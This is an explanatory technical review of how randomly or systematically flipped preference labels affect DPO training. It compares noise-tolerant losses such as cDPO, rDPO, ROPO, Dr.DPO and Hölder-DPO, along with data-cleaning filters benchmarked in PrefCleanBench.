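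Stopping training early limits the effect of randomly flipped labels. In the first steps, every pair has nearly the same weight, so the model moves in the average direction of the labelled examples. If each label is flipped with probability ε, the flips on average scale this movement by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction. Random deviations from that direction shrink as the number of pairs, N, grows. Flipped pairs gain more weight later, but training ends before they can change the direction much.

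The required number of examples grows at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), so raising the fraction of flipped labels, ε, from 20% to 40% requires about nine times as much data. Close to 50%, the risk rises almost linearly towards one half. Gao and colleagues' results have the same general shape, with a gentle slope followed by a steep one.

The theorem's full statement requires cos φ to be below 0.2 and tan φ to be at most √(log N), and both can hold only if N is above roughly 26 billion. No preference dataset is close to that size. The theorem shows what noise tolerance depends on, but evidence that noise tolerance occurs at realistic dataset sizes has to come from experiments.

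Im and Li ran simulations with a few hundred to a few thousand examples, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's persona datasets to answer as though it had a given trait. They compared two traits with 0 to 50% of the labels flipped. The two groups of prompts lay 18.3 units apart in the model's internal representation for "willingness to make acausal trades" (bargains between parties who can't communicate), but only 5.1 apart for "desire to remove safety precautions". Accuracy on the better-separated trait held up to higher flip rates. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated both traits better and was more robust, while a 3-billion-parameter model did worst.

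These answers were at most six tokens long. In the medicine example, whether A is better than B depends on pharmacology, and a model may represent that difference much less cleanly.

### Do some methods tolerate noise better?

Im and Li saw the same general pattern with DPO and two alternatives, IPO and SLiC. Galatolo and Beloucif reported large differences between methods in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (August 2026). They compared DPO with IPO, CPO and KTO. IPO uses a squared loss that targets a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, CPO needs no reference copy of the model, and KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad.

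The wrong labels in this study came from a classifier's mistakes rather than from deliberately flipped labels. The classifier was a linear probe, a very simple model trained on a language model's internal activations for 500 labelled pairs. It then labelled up to 50,000 more pairs. On Anthropic-HH, its labels matched the originals only about 60% of the time. For each of five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the study compared training on the probe's labels with training on the original labels, using the same method for both. An AI judge decided which of the two resulting models answered better.

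| Method | How often the probe-labelled model won or tied |
|---|---|
| DPO | 33–39% |
| CPO | 39–69% |
| KTO | 48–60% |
| IPO | 55–94% |

In a small check on Llama 3.2 3B, four human annotators preferred the probe-labelled model in 76% of comparisons under IPO and 21% under DPO.

Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that IPO tolerates noisy labels and DPO doesn't, though a method can also look tolerant because it hardly learns from the labels. On two other datasets, Nectar and UltraFeedback, they compared the probe's labels with completely random ones. IPO did better with the random labels in all ten comparisons, although the probe was right at least three-quarters of the time on Nectar. DPO did better with the probe's labels in nine of the ten. So bad labels harmed DPO more than IPO, but DPO also learned more from informative ones. Every comparison was within one method, so these results don't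 show that IPO produces a better assistant than DPO.

### Why the results seem to conflict

In some of these experiments preference training seems fragile, while in others it works with nearly half the labels wrong. Much of the difference probably comes from the type of noise. Flips that follow a pattern teach the model a consistent wrong preference. Gao and colleagues found that the type of noise didn't matter, but none of the three types they tested had this effect.

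Cho and colleagues tested this by flipping labels according to length, so that shorter answers appeared to be better. Dr. DPO, one of several corrected losses designed for noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO once these flips reached 20%. Xu, Ye and colleagues gave each pair a score based on the lengths of the answers, how predictable the text was and the model's margin, and flipped every pair that scored above a cutoff. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, and tested it on unflipped pairs. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the margin was positive, and an AI judge, DeepSeek-V3, decided the win rate against the starting model. HH_Golden is a dataset in which the chosen answers are much better than the rejected ones. These are the results for DPO:

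| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate | HH_Golden accuracy | HH_Golden win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 60.1% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 56.4% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 64.7% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

On HH_Golden, the model got 6.5%, 16.5%, 26.7% and 41.4% of test pairs wrong as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 40%. Because the labels were flipped by a rule and not at random, the model could learn that rule along with the preferences, and the close match between the error rate and the flip rate suggests that it did.

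Im and Li remark that their theorem should still apply when each pair has its own flip rate, using the average rate. This works only if the flips are unrelated to content. If annotators mislabel every pair with a long answer, and those pairs are 20% of the data, the average looks harmless but everything the model learns about long answers is backwards.

Training length should also matter, since flipped labels gain weight as margins grow and a model needs repeated passes to memorise them. There is less direct evidence for this, because these experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of training length. Xu, Ye and colleagues trained for one pass and still saw large losses, so stopping early is not enough when the errors follow a pattern.

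The measured effect of wrong labels also depends on the metric. With 10% of labels flipped on HH_Golden, accuracy fell by about 5 points and the win rate by 53. With 40% flipped on UltraFeedback, accuracy was close to chance, but the win rate had almost returned to its level with no flips. (The 0% run on UltraFeedback used a larger, unfiltered training set, so it isn't strictly comparable.) Accuracy measures whether the model ranks two existing answers correctly, while the win rate depends on the answers the model writes and on the judge's preferences. For instance, a model trained on flips that depend partly on length may end up writing answers of a length the judge prefers. Im and Li's guarantee covers only ranking, so it doesn't rule out a fall in the quality of the model's own answers like the one on HH_Golden.

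## Loss functions that tolerate wrong labels

With 20 flipped labels among 100 pairs like the medicine pair, DPO settles at a margin of about 1.4, although nothing about the answers justifies that limit. A developer who can't tell which 20 labels are wrong can still change the loss. They can estimate how many labels are wrong and correct the total loss for that number, without judging any individual pair. Or they can reduce the influence of labels that the model strongly contradicts, assuming that most of them are wrong.

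Both start from DPO's loss on a single pair, L(m) = −log σ(m). L(−m) is the loss on the same pair with its label reversed.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, suggested a simple correction in 2023. Conservative DPO (cDPO) treats every label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong:

loss = (1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m)

Raising m lowers L(m) at the rate σ(−m) and raises L(−m) at the rate σ(m). These two rates add up to 1, so the pair's weight in training, (1 − ε)σ(−m) − εσ(m), simplifies to σ(−m) − ε. DPO's own weight, σ(−m), shrinks as the margin grows but never gets to zero. cDPO's weight reaches zero at

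m = log((1 − ε)/ε),

which is 1.39 for ε = 0.2 and 2.20 for ε = 0.1. Beyond that point the weight is negative, and training pulls the margin back down. This stops a large model from becoming ever more certain of a flipped label that it has memorised.

But cDPO doesn't undo the flips already in the data. Suppose a pair's true margin is 1, so 73.1% of annotators prefer A. A flip rate of 20% lowers A's recorded share to 63.9%, and DPO fits that share with a margin of 0.57. cDPO in effect flips another 20% of the labels, so it fits a share of 58.3% with a margin of 0.34, which is further from the truth than DPO's. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen et al., 2024) shows that cDPO is strictly noise-tolerant only at ε = 0.5. At that setting the weight is already zero when training starts, so the model learns nothing.

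Chowdhury and colleagues proposed subtracting the reversed loss instead of adding it. Their robust DPO (rDPO) uses

loss = [(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)]/(1 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.2 and a true margin of 1, L(1) is 0.313 and L(−1) is 1.313. A correct label has an rDPO loss of (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313)/0.6, or −0.020. A flipped label has a loss of (0.8 × 1.313 − 0.2 × 0.313)/0.6, or 1.647. Since 80% of the labels are correct, the average is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, exactly the DPO loss on clean labels. This equality holds at every margin and for every ε below 0.5.

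In the gradient, rDPO's weight on a pair is σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε), so at ε = 0.2 it adds 1/3 to the weight of every pair, whether or not the label is correct. A flipped label therefore pushes harder in the wrong direction than it does under DPO. For the 100 medicine pairs, at a margin of 3 in favour of the better answers, the 80 correct labels have a combined weight of 30.46 and the 20 flipped ones 25.72. The difference is 4.74, which is what 100 correct labels would contribute under DPO, so rDPO corrects the total without making any single flipped label less harmful.

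The price is a noisier loss. At a margin of 1, the standard deviation of the loss on one pair is 0.67 when ε is 0.2 and 2.4 when ε is 0.4, around an average of 0.313. Training needs more pairs to average this out. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the fitted parameters is at most of the order of

(1/(1 − 2ε))·√(d/n),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. The error shrinks only with the square root of n, so reaching the accuracy that DPO would have on clean labels takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data. That is 2.8 times as much at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as much at 40%. Im and Li's analysis of ordinary training had the same factor in it.

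The result assumes that training adjusts only a last layer on top of fixed features and that the starting model produces a wide enough variety of answers. For a full neural network, the bound has an extra term that doesn't go away with more data.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO by training GPT-2-large, a small 2019 model, to complete film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences by favouring the more positive completion. The researchers kept 10,000 training pairs with a clear winner and flipped each label with probability 40%. After 1,000 steps, the average sentiment score was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO on clean labels also scored 0.99. Both corrections helped in the older two-step method, which trains a reward model and then uses it for reinforcement learning. The score was 0.78 with an uncorrected reward model, 0.87 with cDPO's formula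 and 0.94 with rDPO's. So cDPO's loss can still be useful despite its bias, at least for training a reward model.

These flips were uniform, as rDPO assumes, but errors in real data are less uniform. If annotators mislabel 40% of the pairs with long answers and none of the others, a single ε set to the average error rate corrects too little for the pairs with long answers and too much for the rest.

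Developers don't know ε, either. Chowdhury and colleagues assume it is known in their theory and suggest choosing it in practice by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out pairs. But the held-out labels are usually as noisy as the rest. For the pair with a true margin of 1 and a flip rate of 20%, guessing 10% gives a fitted margin of 0.72, and guessing 30% gives 1.71. With a guess of 40%, no finite margin minimises the loss, so training keeps pushing the margin up.

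Even with the right ε, the rDPO loss on a single pair has no lower bound. As m grows, L(m) approaches zero while L(−m) grows about as fast as m. At ε = 0.2, once m is large, each further unit of margin lowers the loss by about 1/3. If a pair had many labels, the flipped ones would cancel this gain. But most pairs have only one label, so a large enough model can keep lowering its loss by raising the margin on every pair separately, including the flipped ones. The proof rules this out by bounding the size of the parameters. In actual training, something else has to prevent it, such as early stopping.

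### Weakening the labels that a model contradicts

ROPO (robust preference optimisation), the method from Liang and colleagues, adds a term to DPO's loss:

loss = c[L(m) + ασ(−m)], with c = 4α/(1 + α)².

The constant c only scales the loss so that the largest weight is 1, and α, which is at least 1, sets how much the added term counts. That term, σ(−m), is the probability the model gives the opposite label. Unlike L(m), which has no upper limit, it can't exceed 1, so one absurd label can do only limited damage.

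The term is also symmetric, because reversing a label changes it from σ(−m) to σ(m), and the two sum to 1. If labels are flipped at rate ε, the term's average is therefore ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(−m). For any ε below 0.5, flips make the curve shallower but don't move its lowest point, so minimizing the term doesn't require knowing ε.

However, even if only 51% of annotators prefer A, the added term is smallest when the model is completely certain of A. Liang and colleagues keep some of DPO's ordinary loss partly for this reason, since it leads to softer probabilities and might avoid discrimination against minorities.

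With α = 14, the usual setting, the weight on a pair peaks near a margin of zero, falls to 0.39 at a margin of −3, and levels off at 0.25. ROPO therefore reduces the influence of strongly contradicted labels but doesn't eliminate it. To remove these labels, ROPO discards the fifth of pairs with the highest loss partway through training. The model then writes new answers to the prompts from those pairs, and ROPO adds pairs in which an original answer beats a new one. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, injected flips made up 60% of the discarded fifth, compared with 34% when pairs were sorted by DPO's loss.

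In Liang and colleagues' own breakdown, the new loss seems to help more than the filter, which they call the most effective part. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, Mistral-7B trained with DPO won 82.7% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model. The new loss alone raised this to 86.3%, adding the filter raised it to 88.1%, and adding new pairs lowered it to 87.7%. On the original labels, the new loss alone did worse than DPO (89.2% against 90.6%).

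Dr.DPO, from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, gets a similar effect by comparing the pairs in a batch with each other:

loss = −β′ log(average of σ(m)^(1/β′)).

This multiplies DPO's weight on each pair by σ(m)^(1/β′), divided by the batch average of that quantity. Pairs whose labels the model agrees with get more weight than pairs whose labels it contradicts, and a smaller β′ widens the gap. Wu and colleagues give the example of two pairs with log σ(m) of −0.1 and −1.0, where the second pair's label is flipped. At β′ = 0.1, the multipliers are about 2 and 0, so the flipped pair has almost no effect. At the default of β′ = 1, they are 1.4 and 0.6.

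The "Dr" in Dr.DPO stands for "distributionally robustifying", which is confusing. Distributionally robust training normally prepares for the worst plausible mix of data, so it gives more weight to examples with a high loss. Dr.DPO instead gives more weight to pairs with a low loss, although Wu and colleagues also describe that as the worst case. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the term in the usual sense, and its methods, WDPO and KLDPO, prepare a model for users whose preferences differ from the annotators'.

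At β′ = 1, minimizing Dr.DPO's loss is equivalent to minimizing the average of σ(−m), the term that ROPO adds to DPO. The two methods therefore have nearly the same objective, so Dr.DPO shares ROPO's tolerance of uniform label flips and its tendency to turn a narrow majority into certainty.

### Ignoring extreme outliers

Suppose several people measure a table and get about 2 metres, but one types 200 because they were thinking in centimetres. This makes the average useless but barely moves the median, which would move just as far if the error were only 3 metres. Statisticians call an estimator *redescending* if an outlier's influence falls back to zero as the outlier becomes more extreme, so the 200 would have no effect on it.

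*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) applies this standard to preference labels. It measures influence by how far the fitted parameters move when a tiny share of flipped pairs enters the data. The extreme outlier is a flipped pair on which the model favors the other answer so strongly that m goes to minus infinity. DPO behaves like the median because the weight it gives a pair can't exceed 1 but stays close to 1 however extreme the outlier.

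They trace the problem to how DPO compares the model's probabilities with the labels. DPO in effect uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is very sensitive to labels that the model considers nearly impossible. Their replacement, Hölder-DPO, uses a divergence from robust statistics. For one pair, the loss is

−(1 + γ)σ(m)^γ + γσ(m)^(1+γ),

where γ is a positive number, 2 by default. Differentiating this gives a weight proportional to σ(m)^γ σ(−m)². The factor σ(m)^γ makes it redescend, since it goes to zero when the model is sure that the label is wrong.

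Fujisawa and colleagues claim that DPO, IPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr.DPO all lack this property. The claim about Dr.DPO is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' gradient formula, in which σ(m)^(1/β′) also takes the weight to zero. Hölder-DPO does discount contradicted labels more steeply than Dr.DPO. The table gives each method's weight relative to its own weight at a margin of zero, where training starts. It uses ε = 0.2 for cDPO and rDPO, and the settings above for the others.

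| Method | Model agrees with label (m = 3) | Model contradicts label (m = −3) | Model strongly contradicts label (m = −6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.09 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| cDPO | −0.51 | 2.51 | 2.66 |
| rDPO | 0.46 | 1.54 | 1.60 |
| ROPO | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Dr.DPO | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.03 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

At γ = 2, Hölder-DPO's loss on a pair and its loss on the reversed pair add up to −1. ROPO's added term has the same symmetry, and the consequences are the same. Uniform label flips do not change the best solution, and if 51% of the labels on a pair favor one response, long enough training pushes the model's preference for that response to near certainty.

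### Estimating the share of bad labels

Hölder-DPO can also estimate how many labels are wrong, without any clean data to compare them with. If flipped pairs have almost no influence, the model is fitting only the clean part of the data, which makes up a fraction 1 − ε of the whole. Fujisawa and colleagues therefore multiply the model's probabilities by a scale factor, ξ, and solve for the value that fits best. Writing s for σ(m), their formula simplifies to

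ξ = average(s) × average(s^γ)/average(s^(1+γ)),

and the estimated share of bad labels is 1 − ξ. If 80 of 100 labels have s close to 1 and 20 have s close to 0, all three averages are 0.8, so ξ is 0.8 and the estimate is 20%. The method then sorts the pairs by s and marks the lowest 20% as mislabelled.

This relies on the assumption, called tail contamination, that the model can represent the clean preferences exactly and then assigns flipped labels a probability near zero. Near ties break the assumption. Suppose every label is correct, but half of the pairs are clear (s = 0.95) and half are close (s = 0.55). With γ = 2, the formula estimates that 12% of labels are wrong. The estimate can also be too low when all labels are chosen by coin toss. If the model learns nothing from them and s is 0.5 for every pair, the estimate is 0%. The formula measures how uneven the model's agreement with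 the labels is, which only sometimes equals the flip rate.

On film reviews with injected flips, the estimated flip rate was accurate up to a true rate of 20% and then levelled off. At a true rate of 40%, the estimate was 24% with γ = 2, 41% with γ = 6 and 44% with γ = 8. Of the pairs marked as flipped, 93%, 83% and 79% respectively had actually been flipped. With the default γ of 2, the method therefore found only about 55% of the flipped labels. A developer with a real dataset doesn't know the true flip rate, so they can't tell which γ gives the right estimate.

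Fujisawa and colleagues estimated that about 25% of the pairs in Anthropic-HH were bad, the highest share among three unaltered datasets. They consider this consistent with earlier findings, and Yeh and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels they rechecked. But the two figures may refer to different pairs. Among the examples their method removed, Fujisawa and colleagues repeatedly found harmful requests to which both answers provided information. Yeh and colleagues put such pairs in a separate group, also 25%, for pairs with no good answer.

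### True labels that look wrong

A correct label can be an outlier too. Suppose that most annotators are swayed by friendly answers like B, and the model has learned to favour them by a margin of 3. If a pharmacist then correctly labels a new pair in favour of the curt, accurate answer, that label has a margin of −3. Compared with the start of training, DPO gives it nearly twice the weight, Dr.DPO about a fifth and Hölder-DPO about a thirtieth. Under the last two losses, the most informative label in the dataset has almost no effect, because the model has no information about who gave it.

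The tail assumption excludes this case because it requires the model's preferences to be right from the start. In Cho and colleagues' length experiment, where Dr.DPO did worse than plain DPO, the model probably learned the pattern in the flipped labels, so the correct labels then contradicted its preferences.

All margins are zero at the start of training, so these losses give every label equal influence until the model has learned something from the rest of the data. A surprising label loses influence only if most similar pairs point the other way. The methods are therefore a reasonable choice when errors are scattered, but not when they share a cause. The risk is greatest on rare topics, where a handful of expert labels may conflict with thousands of labels on superficially similar questions. Sincere minority preferences lose influence in the same way, even though they are not errors.

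rDPO avoids this problem, since it doesn't discount labels for being surprising. It just needs to know the flip rate.

### Flip rates for individual pairs

Xu, Ye and colleagues combine the two approaches in flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. With their separate flip rate for each pair, ε_x, the loss is

−log[(1 − ε_x)σ(m) + ε_xσ(−m)].

FA-DPO's loss resembles cDPO's, but it takes the logarithm of an average, while cDPO averages two logarithms. If ε_x is right, FA-DPO recovers the true margin of 1 from the recorded share of 63.9%, whereas cDPO arrived at 0.34. FA-DPO also gives less weight to labels the model contradicts. With ε_x = 0.2, a label's weight falls to 0.40 of its starting value at a margin of −3 and to 0.02 at −6.

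A pair with ε_x = 0.5 has no weight. If ε_x is above 0.5, the update changes direction, so FA-DPO effectively relabels the pair. Relabeling the medicine pair would be right if B's tone misled 80% of annotators who really preferred A.

FA-DPO estimates ε_x by logistic regression on six numbers: the average and the difference of the two answers' lengths, of their log-probabilities under the model, and of the rewards that DPO implicitly gives them. After a warm-up, training alternates between updating this flip model and the language model.

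Xu, Ye and colleagues prove that the language model converges on what it would learn from clean data if the flip rates are correct. They also prove that the flip model converges quickly if the language model's preferences are already correct. Each proof assumes that the other model is right, and the labels alone can't show whether either one is. Their tests also favoured the method, because the rule for choosing which labels to flip used the same kinds of feature as the flip model.

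### Weighting individual tokens

All the methods so far treat an answer as a unit. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead weights individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. It gives the example of two answers about Australia's capital. One says that it is Canberra, which was built as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne, and the other says that it is Sydney, as the largest city. The only error in the second answer is the word "Sydney". But if someone flips the label, DPO makes every part of the Canberra answer less likely relative to the reference model, except the opening words that the answers share, which cancel out.

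In theory, the best weight for a token falls exponentially with the product of the pair's flip rate and the size of the gradient the token would contribute. PORT therefore gives less weight to tokens where a mistake is both likely and influential. This weighting minimises an upper bound on the bias that flipped labels add to the gradient. Zhu and colleagues also give a condition under which it strictly reduces the bias, though only if the reweighting is sufficiently gentle. When labels are wrong mostly on close comparisons, the condition amounts to the annotators being less certain than the model.

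The flip rates are unknown, and calculating a gradient for every token would take a lot of compute, so PORT uses token ranks instead. It ranks all the tokens in a batch by the probability the model gives them, then compares the rank of the rejected answer's token with that of the chosen answer's token at each position. An unusually high rank for the rejected token suggests a bad label at that position, and PORT adjusts the weight accordingly. This requires no external reward model and no extra backward pass, which is the more compute-intensive part of a training step.

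The substitute differs greatly from the theory. The twelfth token of one answer usually has nothing to do with the twelfth token of another, especially when their lengths differ greatly. A token's probability also reflects how predictable the phrasing is, and B's friendly phrases may be very predictable. Zhu and colleagues report consistent improvements over methods that weight whole answers, on Anthropic-HH and Alpaca Farm and across several noise settings. It would be useful to know whether those improvements come from detecting errors or from giving less weight to predictable text.

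### How the methods compare in tests

*CompassDPO* (2026) compares several of these losses on safety training, along with its own method, which changes the loss only for selected pairs. The method leaves the labels alone for the first 30% of training. It then finds the pairs with the most negative margins in each batch and mixes in some of the reversed loss, as cDPO does, but limits the total amount of mixing. It also partly caps the highest losses in the batch. This shrinks the updates from those pairs without removing them, since some of those pairs may be hard but correctly labeled.

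The researchers trained four models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 30,000 safety comparisons. These are the results for the two largest models, without any injected label flips. The win rate is based on an AI judge's decisions, and the unsafe share is averaged over four outside benchmarks and two automatic safety judges.

| Method | Llama-3-8B win rate | Llama-3-8B unsafe | Qwen2.5-7B win rate | Qwen2.5-7B unsafe |
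|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69.2% | 22.9% | 75.8% | 14.4% |
| cDPO | 59.5% | 30.7% | 67.7% | 21.3% |
| rDPO | 82.1% | 4.0% | 82.7% | 3.2% |
| Dr.DPO | 82.5% | 2.1% | 88.9% | 1.1% |
| CompassDPO | 84.0% | 2.0% | 90.2% | 0.6% |

DPO performs far worse than the best methods, while CompassDPO and Dr.DPO are close. *CompassDPO* also tested flip rates from 0 to 30% and claims its advantage over the other losses is clearest when labels are deliberately flipped.

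Differences in training strength could explain some of the table's results even if few of PKU-SafeRLHF's labels are wrong. rDPO adds a constant to every pair's weight, so it trains harder than DPO whether or not the labels are wrong, and cDPO subtracts a constant, so it trains less hard. Their results differ from DPO's in the directions we would expect from this. Training strength can't explain Dr.DPO's result, because Dr.DPO's multipliers average 1 across a batch. A model can also lower its unsafe share by refusing more often, so *CompassDPO* measures excessive refusals separately.

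Injected flips at least make the cause of a change clear. The next table shows results from four papers at a flip rate of 40%. Scores are comparable only within a row, and a gap means the paper didn't test that method.

| Test | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Dr.DPO | Paper's own new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues: GPT-2-large, film reviews, sentiment score | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | | rDPO |
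| Wu and colleagues: Pythia-2.8B, Anthropic-HH, accuracy | 55.2% | 55.3% | 57.1% | 58.8% | Dr.DPO |
| Liang and colleagues: Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback, win rate | 82.7% | 58.9% | 83.2% | | ROPO: 87.7% |
| Liang and colleagues: Llama-2-7B, Reddit summaries, win rate | 35.2% | 43.0% | 46.0% | | ROPO: 79.2% |
| Fujisawa and colleagues: NeMo-12B, multilingual chat, win rate | 60.2% | | 59.9% | 62.0% | Hölder-DPO: 64.7% |

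Each new method performs best in the paper that introduces it. The evidence for Dr.DPO is somewhat better than for the others because it also beat DPO and rDPO in Fujisawa and colleagues' test, where it was a competitor to the new method, and *CompassDPO* found the same on clean and public labels. cDPO is usually no better than DPO and sometimes much worse, which fits the earlier calculation.

rDPO's results depend heavily on who runs the test. It scored 0.99 on film reviews with 40% flips in its original paper. Fujisawa and colleagues followed the same procedure for building the data and used the same starting model, and they report that Hölder-DPO beat rDPO with an average score of 0.94. One difference is that they trained for three passes over the data, while Chowdhury and colleagues' 1,000 steps covered about one and a half. Longer training gives rDPO more time to exploit the missing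 lower limit in its loss, although neither paper tests that explanation.

ROPO's lead on Reddit summaries is also hard to attribute to noise. Mistral-7B trained with ROPO already led the DPO-trained version by 79% to 63% on the original labels. Liang and colleagues conclude that the dataset must contain many errors. But ROPO also trains on newly written answers that DPO doesn't use, which could improve the summaries even if every label were correct.

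Flipping 40% of the labels lowered Dr.DPO's accuracy on Anthropic-HH from 66.2% to 58.8% but raised its win rate against the dataset's chosen answers from 56.7% to 61.7%. DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% to 49.0%. Wrong labels shouldn't improve a model, so differences of about five points in these win rates may not mean much.

There is weaker evidence that robust losses help with errors annotators actually made. ROPO, Dr.DPO and CompassDPO all beat DPO on unaltered public data in their own papers, but without knowing which labels are wrong, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from handling them. Fujisawa and colleagues used Hölder-DPO to identify suspect pairs in Anthropic-HH, removed them, and trained again with several methods. All of the methods improved, and plain DPO on the remaining pairs beat Hölder-DPO on the full dataset.

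## Finding and removing unreliable comparisons

Plain DPO succeeded on Fujisawa and colleagues' cleaned dataset, which suggests that developers might do better to fix the data and keep the ordinary loss. Researchers call this approach cleaning, filtering or purification.

Every filter combines a test that picks out suspect pairs with a treatment for them. Suppose a hurried annotator chose B in the medicine pair and a test flags the label. The developer can remove the pair, flip the label so that A becomes the chosen answer, or soften the label by training on a probability instead of a firm choice. If there seems to be a 30% chance that the label is wrong, the softened loss is 0.7L(m) + 0.3L(−m), which is cDPO's formula with an error rate specific to this pair.

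### Four kinds of test

In a *reward-gap* test, the developer trains several reward models on the dataset that needs cleaning. Each model scores both answers in a pair, and the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The developer averages the gaps across the models, ranks the pairs, and treats the lowest 10% or 30%, say, as suspect. This compares each label with the pattern in the others. If annotators usually spot bad medical advice, a stray label favoring it will have a negative gap. If a friendly tone usually misleads them, the test will flag the correct labels instead.

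A *vote* uses reward models that other people trained on other data. Each model votes against a label if it scores the rejected answer higher than the preferred one. The developer can flag a pair when more than half of the models vote against its label, or only when all of them do. Systematic errors in the dataset don't affect the vote, though any that the models share will still bias it.

An *AI judge* is a language model that reads the prompt and both answers and scores each one. If the rejected answer scores higher, the label is suspect. Judges also make systematic errors, such as favouring answers in a particular position, so developers shuffle the order of the answers.

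*Heuristics* mostly ignore the label and identify pairs the model is unlikely to learn much from. One kind tags each prompt to describe the user's request. The developer then keeps the prompts with the most tags (complexity) or those that add tags not yet in the selection (diversity), so a bare greeting would rank low on both measures.

Another heuristic compares how predictable an answer is with and without its prompt. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and the difficulty score is the answer's perplexity given the prompt divided by its perplexity alone. If these are 10 and 20, the score is 0.5. A score above 1 means the prompt makes the answer harder to predict, which suggests that the two are barely related. A very low score means the answer follows so easily from the prompt that there is little left to learn. The developer removes both extremes, or compares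 the chosen answer's score with the rejected one's and treats pairs with the lowest difference as suspect.

### PrefCleanBench

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 such filters in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They used four datasets: Anthropic-HH (160,800 training pairs), UltraFeedback (54,825), PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996) and HelpSteer2 (8,677). After applying a filter, they trained Llama3-8B to imitate the chosen answers and then trained it further with DPO. A reward model not used in the filtering then scored the trained model's answers to test prompts.

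The table shows the average score. Where a test has two numbers, the first is for removing the suspect pairs and the second for flipping their labels.

| Test | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| AI judge (GPT-4o) | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Reward gap (8 models) | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
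| Unanimous vote (6 models) | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
| Majority vote (6 models) | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
| Prompt complexity | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Prompt diversity | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Difficulty of chosen answer | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Difficulty gap | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |

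Removing the pairs that a majority of the reward models rejected was the only filter that beat no cleaning on all four datasets. Most filters lowered scores on at least one dataset, and ten of the 13 did so on UltraFeedback. Removing pairs scored higher than flipping their labels in 16 of 20 cases. Flipping beat no cleaning only three times, once by 0.005.

Yeh and Li then repeated majority removal with four other base models, from Llama3.2-1B to Qwen2.5-7B. The score rose for every model on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but for only three of the five models on UltraFeedback and two on HelpSteer2. Those last two datasets may have fewer bad labels, and HelpSteer2 is so small that losing a pair does more harm.

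The winning filter also takes fairly little compute. Scoring all of Anthropic-HH with the six models took under six hours on four H200 GPUs, while the reward-gap test took up to 16 hours because it had to train its own models first. The GPT-4o judge cost about $350.

### Why removal usually beats flipping

Flipping a label helps only if it is wrong. Suppose that 20 of 100 labels are wrong and a test flags 20 pairs, 12 of which are wrongly labeled. Removing the flagged pairs leaves 80 pairs with 8 wrong labels. Flipping their labels instead leaves 100 pairs with 16 wrong labels, because the test missed 8 errors and flipping created 8 new ones.

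We can compare these outcomes using the theory of uniform flips, in which the amount of data needed grows with 1/(1 − 2ε)². By that measure, the original dataset is equivalent to 36 clean pairs, the flipped version to 46 and the reduced version to 51. If 16 of the 20 flagged labels were wrong, flipping would give the equivalent of 71 clean pairs and removal 65. Flipping is better than removal only when the test is right about more than 14 of the 20 labels it flags, or 70%.

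Many suspect pairs also have no correct label to recover. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any product data. The answers to these prompts tended to be generic or invented, so swapping which answer is preferred doesn't help. Some of the other flagged pairs had correct labels, and flipping those would make them wrong.

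Flipping the preference label also doesn't help when both answers are harmful. In PrefCleanBench, the model is trained to imitate the newly chosen answer before DPO begins, so a bad flip harms both stages of training.

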